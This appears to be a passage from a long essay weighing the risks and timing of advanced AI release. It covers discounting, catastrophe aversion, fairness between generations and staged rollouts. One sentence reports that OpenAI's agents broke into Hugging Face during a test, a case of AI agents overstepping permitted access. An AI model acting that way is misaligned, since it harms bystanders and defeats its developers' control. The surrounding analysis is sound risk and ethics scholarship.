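In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom fears that policymakers will treat Bostrom's paper as advice, and notes that it includes cases where immediate release is best even at a 95% risk. This happens in the simplest model when safety work makes no progress, but a 3% discount rate changes the answer in the same case to "never". His broader objections do not depend on the extreme cases. Haggstrom, who is 58, cares about future generations, a concern Bostrom's calculation leaves out. He expects that most people would find it absurd to name any chance of being killed in 2030 that they would accept in return for living to 1,000. He offers no survey, but this fits Bostrom's own prediction that people would refuse the coin flip. Haggstrom would also require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

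A commenter on the forum version of Bostrom's paper similarly argued that a count of healthy life-years misses much of what people want, such as for their children to be happy, for the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He replied that concern for children favours delay, that concern for parents favours haste, and that AI might help people understand the world better. He said the wish for the world not to end belonged in an analysis of existential risk that he had set aside. This is a large concession, because a strong preference among people now alive for humanity's survival would count even on a person-affecting view.

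Another commenter asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned this way. A gamble that gave a medieval cohort a 10% chance of gaining 1,400 years of life and a 90% chance of extinction would easily have passed the first test. If the cohort had taken it and lost, nobody alive today would have been born. Bostrom answered that governments already give far more weight to present citizens than to people in the distant future, and that philosophers often work out what follows from a view they don't fully hold. Both points are fair, but they don't make the medieval gamble more attractive.

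A third criticism is based on a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk can also represent the share of people who die at the release. In the simple model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to a certainty that 97% of people die and the rest live for 1,400 years. The critic argued that most people would be appalled by the second option, even though it leaves survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom replied that the simple model measures only life expectancy and ignores how unequally the years are distributed. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing a risky technology to go ahead.

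### The answer when future people count

Bostrom's best-known work on delay, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), reached a very different conclusion. It took an impersonal view and showed that even very long delays to technological progress can be best if they lower existential risk. Suppose that humanity could flourish for a million years after a successful release. Losing the first 10,000 of those years to delay would reduce the total by 1%, so the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point and added no other danger. The 2026 paper does not withdraw this argument. Bostrom planned to include an impersonal analysis but left it out because the paper was already long, and he says he may never write it.

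The forum post *Possible Divergence in AGI Risk Tolerance between Selfish and Altruistic agents* gives the example of a 55-year-old choosing between a release today with a 50% risk of extinction and one in 70 years with a 1% risk. Releasing today may be the better choice for a selfish person who would otherwise die before the later release, but it is much worse than waiting for anyone who counts all the generations that might follow.

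However, an impersonal view need not favour delay. The essay *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* argues that the case for delay differs from the case for stopping an asteroid. An asteroid would rule out any later civilisation, whereas AI systems that killed humanity could outlast it. The size of the loss would then depend partly on whether those systems' lives had value of their own.

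People can want a much longer wait without taking a fully impersonal view. In Bostrom's simple model with a 50% starting risk that falls by 10% a year, the selfish optimum is a wait of 9.4 years, which gives each person a life expectancy of about 910 years and leaves a 19% risk of extinction. If people gave up a tenth of that life expectancy for later generations, they could wait almost 20 years and release at a risk of about 6%.

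## Should losses to later and richer cohorts count for less?

A discount rate of 3% a year was enough to cut the highest risk worth taking in Bostrom's simplest calculation from 97% to 44%. Economists usually justify such rates with the Ramsey rule, named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher. The rule does not appear in his 1928 paper on saving, but it follows from his argument, as Beard and Kaczmarek explain in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*:

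*r* = ρ + η*g*.

Here *r* is the yearly discount rate on consumption, ρ is pure time preference, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and η is inequality aversion, the same quantity as relative risk aversion in Growiec and Prettner's model. If η is 1.5, an extra dollar does someone twice as rich about 35% as much good.

### Goods and lives

Suppose that ρ is 0.1% a year, η is 1.5 and *g* is 2% a year. The discount rate is then 0.1% + 1.5 × 2% = 3.1%, so a unit of consumption lost in 50 years counts for e^(−0.031 × 50), or about 21%, of a unit lost today. Growth accounts for nearly all of this discount. In 50 years people will be about 2.7 times as rich, so an extra unit will do them only about 22% as much good, and pure time preference lowers that to 21%. A unit of welfare lost in 50 years counts for about 95% of one lost today, because only pure time preference applies to it.

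The growth term is therefore a reason to give less weight to later people's goods, but not to their lives. If a fault in today's AI systems kills 100 people 50 years from now, being rich will not make death any less bad for them. Yet the loss would count as 21 deaths at a discount rate of 3.1%, and as 95 at a rate of 0.1%.

Analysts can make this mistake without noticing if they first convert deaths into money. If a life contains as much welfare in 50 years as now, it will be worth about 4.5 times as many goods, because each unit of goods will add less welfare. Discounting that larger sum at 3.1% a year again gives 95% of a life's value today, whereas discounting an unchanged $10 million gives 21%. In their cautious estimate, Shulman and Thornley discounted an unchanged value, which nearly halved the estimated benefits of their programme.

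Even for goods, the discount is only as reliable as the growth forecast. If a catastrophe made people 1% poorer every year, the discount rate would be 0.1% − 1.5% = −1.4%, and a unit of goods lost in 50 years would count about twice as much as one lost today.

A high η also strengthens the case for redistribution between people alive at the same time. The economist William Nordhaus favoured a fairly high value in his criticism of Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change. Stern and Chris Taylor replied that η = 3 would justify taking money from a rich person to help someone with a fifth as much, even if over 99% of it were lost. At η = 1.5, the transfer would still be worthwhile if 91% were lost. Anyone who discounts losses to later cohorts because they will be richer should either support a great deal of redistribution today or explain why inequality between cohorts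 matters more.

### The dispute about pure time preference

Pure time preference gives later welfare less weight even if later people are no richer. Many moral philosophers reject it. Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that, from an impartial point of view, when someone lives cannot affect the value of their happiness. Ramsey called pure time preference "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination. He may not have held this view firmly, since he wrote elsewhere that the distant end of the world had almost no present value.

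The philosopher Derek Parfit objected that some later people will be worse off than people today. A single discount rate for everyone born in a given year discounts the welfare of these people as well as that of their richer contemporaries. Even small rates have extreme effects over long periods. At 1% a year, one death today counts for as much as about 21,000 deaths 1,000 years from now.

The economist Kenneth Arrow defended pure time preference because morality might otherwise demand too much of the present generation. Suppose only the first generation can make an investment, and each unit it gives up provides every later generation with 0.001 units. Without pure time preference, and if later generations are no richer, the total benefit exceeds the cost after 1,000 generations. The first generation should then keep giving up units until it has very little left. Arrow called this "an incredible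 and unacceptable strain on the present generation". If each generation's welfare counted 1% less than that of the one before, all the later benefits from a unit given up would be worth only about 0.1 units, and the first generation could refuse to invest.

Arrow's example shows that impartial concern for an endless future can require too much sacrifice. But a limit on how much any generation must sacrifice would also solve this problem, without making a later person's suffering count for less.

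Beard and Kaczmarek offer further arguments, which they think are strongest together. One is about equality. Today's billionaires could do much more for today's poor and still be rich, but many future people may be richer than today's billionaires, so it may be unfair to ask the present generation to pay for reducing future poverty as well. Another is about special duties. Parents may care more about their own children than about strangers, and the philosopher Andreas Mogensen suggests that a generation may likewise care most about the next one, its children. He accepts that this depends on distance in the family tree, which only roughly matches distance in time.

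Their most distinctive argument is about who can help whom. They imagine two collapsed mine shafts, A and B, joined by a tunnel that people can pass through only from A to B. Miners in A can get help only from rescuers in A, whereas miners in B can get it from both shafts. If all the rescuers cared equally about everyone, the miners in B would receive more care in total, so rescuers in A should favour the miners there. Earlier and later people are in a similar position, because nobody can travel back to help the earlier ones.

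This argument works when later people can deal with a problem themselves, but not when developers can correct an AI fault only before release, or when extinction leaves nobody to help later. Beard and Kaczmarek recognise a related difficulty, that we might know later people will not help one another, but leave it for future work.

They conclude that pure time preference would only slightly weaken the case for preventing extinction but would greatly weaken the case for small improvements to the distant future. Whether they are right depends on the rate. If welfare stays constant, an endless future discounted at an annual rate of ρ counts for 1/ρ years of present welfare, or 1,000 years at 0.1% and 100 years at 1%. Preventing the loss of 100 years of everybody's welfare would still justify a large safety investment. But for someone who hopes that humanity will last a million years, a 1% rate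 removes 99.99% of what is at stake.

### Why a chance of extinction enters the discount rate

People who reject pure time preference may still discount later cohorts' welfare because those cohorts might never exist. Stern's review set ρ at 0.1% a year for this reason alone. The 95% in the example is then the chance that humanity survives 50 years. Over a century, the same rate implies a 9.5% chance of extinction.

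Counting only people alive today would give a different discount rate. As Beard and Kaczmarek point out, the relevant risk would then be the yearly death rate of about 0.8%, and a unit of welfare in 50 years would count for about 67% as much as one today.

The discount rate should include only background risk, which the decision cannot change. If releasing an AI system might itself cause extinction, the lost welfare is a harm of the release. A developer that included this risk in the discount rate would give future welfare less weight because of a danger that its own release had created.

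### The Paradox of Doom

Since a higher chance of extinction raises the discount rate, it could weaken people's motive to prevent extinction. Growiec and Prettner (2025) develop this argument in *The Paradox of Doom*, using a model in which, each year, each person has a constant chance *m* of dying individually and humanity has a chance *M* of going extinct. A selfish person gives next year's welfare a weight of (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*). Someone who cares equally about all their descendants, in a family whose births balance its deaths, gives it a weight of 1 − *M*, because new births make up for individual deaths but not for extinction.

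If *m* is 1% a year, welfare in 50 years has these weights:

| Believed extinction risk per year | Selfish person | Person who cares equally about descendants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 58% | 95% |
| 1% | 37% | 61% |

Both kinds of people become more impatient when they believe extinction is more likely. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the incentive to prevent extinction weakens as the danger grows, and suggest that this helps explain low spending on AI risk, pandemics and climate change.

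However, their model does not include any safety spending. A simple extension can test whether the conclusion holds when spending reduces the risk. Suppose that the world's welfare stays at one unit a year for as long as humanity survives, and that pure time preference is 1% a year. If the yearly extinction risk is *h*, the whole future is worth about 1/(0.01 + *h*) units. That is 91 units at a risk of 0.1% and 50 units at a risk of 1%. Four projects would then have the following values:

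| Project | Value if the yearly risk is 0.1% | Value if the yearly risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Produces one unit of welfare in 50 years if humanity survives | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Lowers this year's risk by 0.1 percentage points | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Halves this year's risk | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Halves the risk in every year | 4.3 | 16.7 |

The paradox holds for an ordinary long-term investment and for a safety measure that removes a fixed amount of risk. But if a measure removes a fixed share of the risk, a higher risk makes it more valuable. Jones's 2025 model works the same way, so the best safety budget in it rose with the initial risk.

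The result also depends on pure time preference. With no time preference, halving this year's risk would be worth half a unit at both levels of risk, while halving the risk in every year would be worth 1,000 units at the lower level but only 100 at the higher one. The paradox therefore affects the most patient people most. It arises only when the risk is continuing. A one-off risk does not shorten the future of those who survive it, so halving a one-off risk of 10% is worth ten times as much as halving one of 1%.

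Growiec and Prettner allow one exception to their argument, for people who believe that a measure will lower the risk. These people can support the measure and also expect a longer future. This is a large exception, because every safety measure is meant to lower the risk. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner conclude that even an unlikely catastrophe justifies substantial investment in AI safety. The paradox is more convincing as an explanation of why frightened people might neglect schools or pensions. Even there the effect could be small, since a review of experiments cited by Growiec and Prettner found that people already discount the future at an average of about 33% a year.

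### Will richer cohorts buy more safety?

If extra goods matter less to richer cohorts, safety should matter more to them. In *Life and Growth*, Jones (2016) studies an economy in which some technologies save lives and others threaten them, and finds that, on standard assumptions, the value of life may rise faster than consumption. As people consume more in a year, further consumption does them less good, but an extra year of life lets them enjoy everything they have for another year.

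For example, suppose inequality aversion is 1.5 and a year of life is worth four times a person's annual consumption. If people become four times as rich, a year of life will be worth ten times their new annual consumption, so its value in goods will have risen tenfold. Health spending fits this pattern. According to *Life and growth*, a summary of Jones's research, health spending rose as a share of GDP in every OECD country with data for the period he examined.

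Jones concludes that the best growth rate may be far below what is possible, and in some cases zero. In one version of his model, each new technology carries some chance of catastrophe. If inequality aversion is above 1, people eventually become rich enough that they should stop developing new technologies. A poorer cohort may therefore take risks that its richer successors would have refused.

### A hazard that rises and then falls

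Later cohorts' greater willingness to pay for safety could also be a reason to get rich sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with a hazard rate that depends only on how advanced technology is. Suppose technology must pass through a dangerous stage, with a hazard rate of 0.5% a year, before it reaches a safe one. If the dangerous stage lasts 40 years, the total risk is 18%. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 20 years and the total risk is 9.5%. A society would eventually suffer a catastrophe if it stopped advancing in the dangerous stage, or if no safe stage ever came, however fast it advanced.

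To explain why a safe stage might come, they add a planner who can give up consumption for safety. The hazard rate becomes

*h* = *kA*^α*x*^β,

where *A* is the level of technology, *x* is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy, and *k* is a constant. The exponent α describes how strongly better technology raises the hazard, and β how strongly giving up consumption lowers it. At first people are poor, so the planner lets them consume everything and the hazard rises. Once they are rich enough, the planner gives up a growing share of consumption and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that some economists have proposed for pollution.

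In their illustration, inequality aversion is 1.5, technology improves by 2% a year and today's hazard rate is 0.1% a year. The hazard rate peaks in about 25 years. In the long run, it falls by 0.4% a year while consumption still grows by 0.8% a year. The chance that humanity never suffers such a catastrophe is about 65%. If technology suddenly jumped ten years ahead, people would avoid the risk of those ten years, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether would rise by about 0.7 percentage points.

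Later cohorts bear most of the risk in this example. Of the 35% chance of catastrophe, only about 3 percentage points fall in the 25 years before the peak. The planner accepts such a slow decline partly because it discounts later welfare at 2% a year, on top of any effect of growth.

In the abstract of a newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and may be high. They say people have to choose between more consumption and less risk only when growth exceeds that rate.

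### When faster growth does not help

In the 2024 model, long-term survival is possible only if inequality aversion is above 1. Otherwise people keep valuing extra consumption so much that the hazard never falls fast enough, and eventual catastrophe is certain. Survival also requires β to be larger than α in the formula. If it isn't, people can keep the hazard down only by cutting their consumption towards zero.

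Technology must also advance evenly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety policies improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology speeds up. The acceleration makes it certain that humanity won't survive, when it otherwise might have. AI development could resemble this example if automation made capability researchers more productive than safety researchers, as in the laboratory with 100 staff.

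The argument is weaker still for one-off risks. If every new technology is a separate trial with a fixed chance of catastrophe, speeding up only brings the same trials forward and leaves the total risk unchanged. Stopping before the dangerous trials would be safest. If haste makes each trial more dangerous, faster growth can raise the total. For example, if doubling the speed quadruples the yearly hazard, the total risk doubles even though the trials take half the time. A planner who spends enough extra on safety could still bring the total down, but much depends on whether one safety measure can protect against several trials. Monitoring wastewater for new pathogens can do this, whereas protective equipment has to be bought for each laboratory. Since many people see AI mainly as a one-off risk, the model's central result is a poor guide to how fast AI should advance.

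Finally, the planner in the model chooses the best policy for everyone, whereas real governments compete. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that fear of being conquered can lead a country to spend on dangerous technology however rich it is. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their result. They also warn against using the result to oppose regulation, because in their model growth reduces risk largely by making strict regulation worthwhile sooner.

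### How short is the dangerous period?

Many people who think the risk of extinction is high also think preventing it is enormously valuable, because so many later cohorts could follow. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that these beliefs are in tension. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction in every century, it can expect only about four more centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is then worth ten years of welfare for the whole world, which is substantial but far from astronomical.

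The value can be much larger if the danger soon passes. The next table shows what the same cut is worth, in centuries of present welfare, if the risk stays at 20% per century for a time and then falls:

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% per century |
|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 |

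Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on staying alive. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so soon. The astronomer Carl Sagan and Toby Ord hoped that humanity would become wise enough to control its technology, but Thorstad finds little explanation of how greater wisdom would reduce the risk enough. For example, a country with 5% of the world's population that began to care about everyone in the world would have at most 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction, and he thinks the risk would have to fall by a much larger factor.

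Thorstad considers the economic argument one of the best arguments that the dangerous period will be short, but he criticises the version in Aschenbrenner (2020), *Existential risk and growth*, because consumption drives the risk in it, whereas most of the feared dangers, including AI, come from technology. The 2024 model addresses this objection by making the hazard depend directly on technology, but it does not address the objection that safety technology can itself be dangerous. For instance, a system for deflecting asteroids could also direct one towards Earth. Thorstad also expects countries to spend too little on safety, for the same reason that Shulman and Thornley give.

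The Kuznets curve may also fall too slowly for the dangerous period to be short, as the astronomical argument requires. At the long-run rate in the 2024 illustration, the hazard would take more than a thousand years after its peak to fall to 0.1% per century. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of their figures to make the curve easy to see, so the illustration is not a forecast, but it shows that a hazard can rise and then fall without the danger ending soon.

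Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI itself could end the dangerous period, for example by giving control of civilisation to a single entity able to manage every other risk. Humanity would first have to survive creating that entity, and the cohort that took this one-off risk would probably be poorer than the later cohorts it was trying to protect.

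## Is it fairer to take a risk once or to spread it over many cohorts?

A single dangerous step sometimes offers a way out of a danger that would otherwise return in every period. Suppose ten equal cohorts live one after another, and a catastrophe in any period would cost that cohort and all later ones everything. They could run a 5% risk once, at the start, and be safe afterwards, or they could put up with a 1% risk in every period. Under the second plan, cohort *n*'s chance of losing everything is 1 − 0.99ⁿ:

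| | 5% risk once | 1% risk in every period |
|---|---|---|
| Cohort 1's chance of losing everything | 5% | 1.0% |
| Cohort 5's chance | 5% | 4.9% |
| Cohort 6's chance | 5% | 5.9% |
| Cohort 10's chance | 5% | 9.6% |
| Average number of cohorts lost | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Chance of losing all ten cohorts | 5% | 1% |

The average loss is nearly the same either way, but the first five cohorts do better with the series of small risks and the last five do better with the single large one. If all ten could vote, the result would be a tie. But only the earliest cohorts are alive at the time of the vote, and they would choose the series out of self-interest.

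The first cohort would choose to spread the risk even if this were much worse for later cohorts. With a 4% risk in every period, the first cohort's risk is still below 5%, but the tenth cohort's rises to 34% and the average loss rises to nearly two cohorts.

In each period, the cohort that inherits the 1% risk faces the same choice. It can take the 5% step, which multiplies its own risk by five, or leave the step to its successors. If every cohort leaves it, the 1% risk never ends. This matters little over ten cohorts, but over 100, an average of 37 cohorts are lost to the repeated 1% risk, compared with only five to the single 5% risk. With 100 cohorts, waiting one period for more safety work benefits them as a group if it lowers the risk of the step by more than about one percentage point.

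### Equal chances and equal outcomes

When a decision may lead to deaths, people can want a fair process, a fair result or both. Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, define the two separately. Roughly, the process is fair if everyone faces the same risk beforehand, and the result is fair if everyone ends up equally well or badly off.

The economist Peter Diamond gave the standard example in 1967. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2009) retells it with two people, Ann and Bob. Somebody must decide whether to give a single prize to Ann or toss a coin for it. Either way, one person gets the prize and the other gets nothing. Someone who cares only about total welfare, or only about how equal the result is, therefore has no reason to toss the coin. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Bob a chance.

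The same distinction applies to dangers. Here are four ways for Ann and Bob to face an average of one death between them:

| | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die | Equal chances? | Equal outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann dies for certain | 0% | 100% | 0% | No | No |
| A coin toss decides who dies | 0% | 100% | 0% | Yes | No |
| Each runs a separate 50% risk | 25% | 50% | 25% | Yes | Half the time |
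| Both run one shared 50% risk | 50% | 0% | 50% | Yes | Yes |

For the ten cohorts, the single 5% risk resembles the last row, because every cohort has the same chance and the same outcome. The series is unequal in both respects. The cohorts' chances range from 1% to 9.6%, and a catastrophe halfway through would spare the early cohorts but not the later ones. Both kinds of fairness therefore favour the single risk. The best impartial argument for the series is that it makes the loss of all ten cohorts much less likely.

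Fleurbaey argues against judging a policy by people's prospects alone. Suppose climate change will either help cold regions and hurt hot ones or do the reverse, and the final distribution of welfare will be much worse in both cases. If nobody knows which regions will gain, each person's prospects may look no worse than before. A comparison of those prospects alone would then count the change as harmless, even though it is certain to do harm.

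He prefers to score each possible result and then average the scores. A result's score is the level of welfare that, if everyone had it, would be just as good as the actual distribution. With one simple formula, a result that gives Ann 4 units and Bob none scores ((√4 + √0)/2)² = 1, although their average is 2. If each of the ten cohorts has 100 units when it lives and none otherwise, the single risk scores 95 and the series scores 93.1. Average welfare in the series is 94.7, so inequality between cohorts lowers its score by about 1.6 points.

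This calculation treats a cohort that never lives as a group of people with nothing, which someone with a person-affecting view would reject. Diamond's argument has a similar difficulty, because Bob may be glad that he had a chance at the prize, but people who never exist can't be glad of anything.

### Why equal chances can mean more deaths at once

Fairness can also conflict with the wish to avoid large disasters. Suppose that either Ann dies for certain, or she and Bob each run an independent 50% risk of death. One person dies on average in both cases. The second option is fairer in that it singles nobody out, but it carries a 25% chance that both die.

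Ralph Keeney, who studies decisions about public safety, proved in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that this conflict is general. The two-person case shows why. Let *B*₁ be how bad one death is and *B*₂ how bad two deaths are. Separate risks are better than one certain death only if

0.5 × *B*₁ + 0.25 × *B*₂ < *B*₁,

which simplifies to *B*₂ < 2*B*₁. A planner who prefers the separate risks must therefore think that two deaths together are less than twice as bad as one. Catastrophe aversion is the opposite attitude, a preference for avoiding large numbers of deaths at once even if the average number stays the same. A catastrophe-averse planner thinks that two deaths are more than twice as bad as one, and would let Ann die.

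This reasoning applies to a planner who looks only at the number of deaths. Someone else could think that two deaths are exactly twice as bad as one and still object to singling out Ann. Keeney also assumed that one person's fate doesn't affect another's. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) extends his result to connected risks, because real catastrophes often strike many people through the same cause. Some connections remove the conflict. For example, if a coin toss decides whether Ann or Bob dies, they face equal chances and cannot both die.

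This solution doesn't work for extinction. If the third cohort dies out, there will be no fourth, so any risk in a later period falls only on the cohorts still to come. All ten cohorts can have the same chance only if the whole risk is taken at the start. If society could recover from the disaster, each cohort could instead carry a separate, equal risk.

Fleurbaey thinks catastrophe aversion appeals to people mainly because they imagine that a disaster in one generation will endanger the next. If so, the later victims should count as further losses. Adding a penalty for the size of the disaster would then count the same harm twice.

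### What people choose in surveys

Most evidence since 1975 suggests that people accept a rare severe accident more readily than many small ones. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stated that year that the public seemed to have the opposite preference. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) lists 19 results from studies of choices about lives. Thirteen show people accepting the more catastrophic option, three show catastrophe aversion and three are mixed.

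Some of this acceptance probably reflects a wish for fairness. In one study they describe, 53 people had to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. Equal doses would leave everyone with a 10% risk of death. Double doses for the northern half would leave northerners with a 5% risk and southerners with 15%. Both plans meant ten deaths on average, but equal doses made very high and very low death tolls more likely. All but one person chose equal doses, and their choices almost perfectly matched their views of which plan was fairer.

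Fairness can't explain every result. When researchers asked 222 people about accidents on the London Underground, 67% thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, and 20% thought the single accident was worse. Rheinberger and Treich suggest that people become less sensitive to each extra death as the total rises. In another study, people wanted to hold a planner accountable for many small accidents but regarded rare large ones as bad luck.

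Changing the question can reverse people's answers. *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982) reported that 100 of 118 people preferred one certain death in a group of 100 to a separate 1% risk of death for each member. In a later replication, 42 of 53 preferred the separate risks. Wording can also change the majority's choice. In a well-known problem about a disease that threatens 600 people, 72% chose the certain result when the question described lives saved, but 78% chose the gamble when it described deaths.

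The type of danger may matter most for AI. A study of nuclear accidents found catastrophe aversion, while one of road accidents did not. Rheinberger and Treich link this to dread and to how little control people have over a nuclear accident. Many people might feel the same way about AI. But the surveys use hypothetical choices, and most concern fewer than 1,000 lives. They also concern people at risk now, so they are weak evidence about whether anyone would choose the 5% risk for the sake of a tenth cohort.

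### Aversion to catastrophe across generations

In *Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?*, Bommier and Zuber (2008) apply Keeney's choice to successive generations. They compare losing the last generation for certain with a 50% chance of losing the last two together. Both options lose one generation on average, and a catastrophe-averse planner chooses the certain loss.

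In their model, such a planner gives slightly less value to each additional cohort that lives. If the cohorts are equally well off and each adds a fraction *a* less value than the one before, the planner prefers the series of 1% risks to the single 5% risk when *a* is above about 4%. With 100 cohorts, *a* would have to be above about 19%, because the series then loses so many more cohorts. A mild aversion to catastrophe can therefore justify a short series, but a long series requires a strong aversion.

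Catastrophe aversion also affects how much people should save or invest for later cohorts. If the chance of extinction in each period is *p*, Bommier and Zuber show that the planner discounts later welfare at a rate of

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *a*.

If *p* is 0.1% and *a* is 4%, the planner discounts the future at 4.1% per period, even with no pure time preference. This is because the planner especially wants to avoid a history in which only a few cohorts lived and gave up their resources for successors who never came. So, oddly, a strong fear of catastrophe can reduce how much a cohort is willing to sacrifice for the distant future. A planner who prefers equal risks has a negative *a* and discounts at a rate below the chance of extinction.

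Asheim and Zuber (2016), in *Evaluating intergenerational risks*, reject this aversion to uncertainty about how many people will live. They consider the kind of society future people are born into more important than the risks people face within their own lives. On their approach, if everyone who lives is equally well off, only the expected number of people matters. The single risk is then slightly better than the series of 1% risks, and the two would be equally good if each risk in the series were about 0.935%.

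Asheim and Zuber give more weight to cohorts that are worse off. This favours spreading the risk if later cohorts are rich, because losing them then counts for less, and favours taking it once if they are poor. They acknowledge the drawback that people's choices may depend on futures that can no longer happen, so a later cohort might have reason to abandon a plan that was best when an earlier one made it.

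These disagreements may matter less in practice than in theory. *Opposite ethical views converge under the threat of catastrophic climate change* (Méjean, Pottier and colleagues, 2023) found that people with very strong and very weak aversion to inequality should both support immediate action on climate change. They may not agree in the same way on AI policy, because a pause and an early release can each move risk onto a different cohort.

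### Who goes first in a staged release

A developer can release an AI system to a small group first and admit more users as it finds and fixes faults. The early users are a deployment cohort whose experience protects the next one. Keeney's *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk* (1980) describes a similar imbalance in large projects such as power plants, where often a small group runs the risks while a different group gets the benefits.

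How much a small first group helps depends on the type of harm. Suppose a developer can start with 10,000 users or release a system to 10 million at once:

| Danger, with invented figures | 10,000 users | 10 million users |
|---|---|---|
| A fault seriously harms 1 user in 1,000 | 10 people harmed | 10,000 people harmed |
| 1 user in a billion causes a global catastrophe | 0.001% chance of catastrophe | 1% chance of catastrophe |
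| The system has a 1% chance of causing a global catastrophe as soon as it runs | 1% chance of catastrophe | 1% chance of catastrophe |

Staging works best against the fault in the first row. If the developer notices the ten injuries and repairs the system, nearly 10,000 other people avoid injury. A fault that harms only one user in 100,000 could still get through, because there is a 90% chance that it harms none of the first 10,000 users. A one-month trial will also miss a fault that takes a year to cause harm, however many people take part.

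A small trial release mostly delays the risk from rare misuse. Catastrophe is unlikely while there are few users, but having few users also makes the trial unlikely to reveal the danger. Once the developer gives everyone access, the chance of catastrophe rises to 1% unless the developer has improved the safeguards for reasons other than the trial.

Staging does not reduce the danger in the last row, because the first user's session exposes everyone. Only work done before the system runs, such as testing its parts separately or isolating it securely, can lower that risk.

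Staging a release need not make the first users worse off, though it may look unfair to them. With the fault in the first row, each of them runs a 1-in-1,000 risk whether the developer starts with 10,000 people or releases the system to everyone. Releasing it to everyone at once would make the risks equal only by exposing millions of others. The unfairness is more serious if the developer uses the trial to replace safety work it would otherwise have done beforehand, because the first users then run an extra risk that saves the developer money.

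A lottery could give everyone an equal chance, as in Diamond's example. If the developer chose the first 10,000 users at random from the 10 million, each person would have a one-in-a-million chance of being harmed in the trial. But volunteers may understand the risk better, and some will gladly accept it in exchange for early access. Choosing volunteers seems fairer as long as the same people don't have to go first every time, for example because their employer always adopts new systems early.

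### What early drug trials do differently

Early drug trials also expose a few people to risk so that many others can benefit. Healthy volunteers often go first and usually gain nothing medically, so researchers must follow rules that protect them. An ethics committee reviews the plan, volunteers consent and can leave at any time, and doses start low and rise in steps. Researchers also specify in advance which reactions will stop the trial.

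In a 2006 trial in London, researchers gave the antibody TGN1412 to six healthy men in quick succession, and all six became critically ill. If the researchers had waited long enough after the first dose, the other five men would probably have escaped harm. European regulators later advised researchers to give a new drug to one person and watch for reactions before treating the next.

AI developers could use similar rules. They could start by limiting both what a system can do and how many people use it, decide in advance which incidents will stop the release, and give someone outside the sales team the power to stop it. They could also tell early users which faults they are looking for, so that users know what to report.

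The comparison with drug trials is weakest for people outside the trial. A drug mainly endangers the volunteers who take it, whereas an AI system can harm people who never agreed to use it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, there were no early users whose number could have been limited. Bystanders can't withdraw as trial volunteers can, so a developer that wants to protect them has to restrict what the system can reach before letting anyone use it.

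## What do people alive today owe to later people and later AI systems?

Bystanders can't withdraw from an AI test, but they can complain, sue or vote. People born after a release can't do any of these things before the developer acts, so their protection depends on what people alive at the time believe they owe to later generations.

Suppose a developer could remove a fault from an AI system by delaying its release for six months, but doesn't. Later developers build on the system and copy the fault without noticing. In fifty years, there is a 10% chance that the fault shuts down a region's water and power and kills 1,000 people. The delay would have cost each of the system's 10 million users $50 in lost benefits.

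A utilitarian adds up everyone's welfare, no matter when they live. The fault causes 100 expected deaths, which at $10 million a life is a loss of $1 billion, while the delay costs $500 million, so the developer should have delayed. If the delay had cost each user $150, or $1.5 billion in all, the developer would have been right to go ahead. On this view, enough small gains can outweigh any number of deaths.

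A prioritarian would give the victims extra weight, because someone who dies at 30 has a bad life in one important respect, however rich their society is. If each death counted double, the loss would be $2 billion and the developer should have delayed even at $150 a user. As with the age groups in Bostrom's model, the answer depends largely on what counts as being worse off.

Kenneth Arrow's objection that impartial concern for a long future can demand too much of people alive today applies to both methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar objection to prioritarianism, but notes that it loses its force if all later people will be better off than most people today.

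### Rawls's just savings principle

The political philosopher John Rawls asked what rules people would choose if they did not know their place in society. In his version for generations, the choosers know that they all belong to the same generation but not which one. The difficulty is that their choice cannot change whether earlier generations saved for them, so selfish choosers might decide to save nothing for later generations.

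In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls assumed that the people choosing principles of justice care about their descendants. He later dropped this assumption and required them to choose a rule that they would want every earlier generation to have followed. Under the resulting just savings principle, each generation must save until just institutions are secure, and after that it need only maintain them. Rawls added that people should leave their descendants at least the equivalent of what they received.

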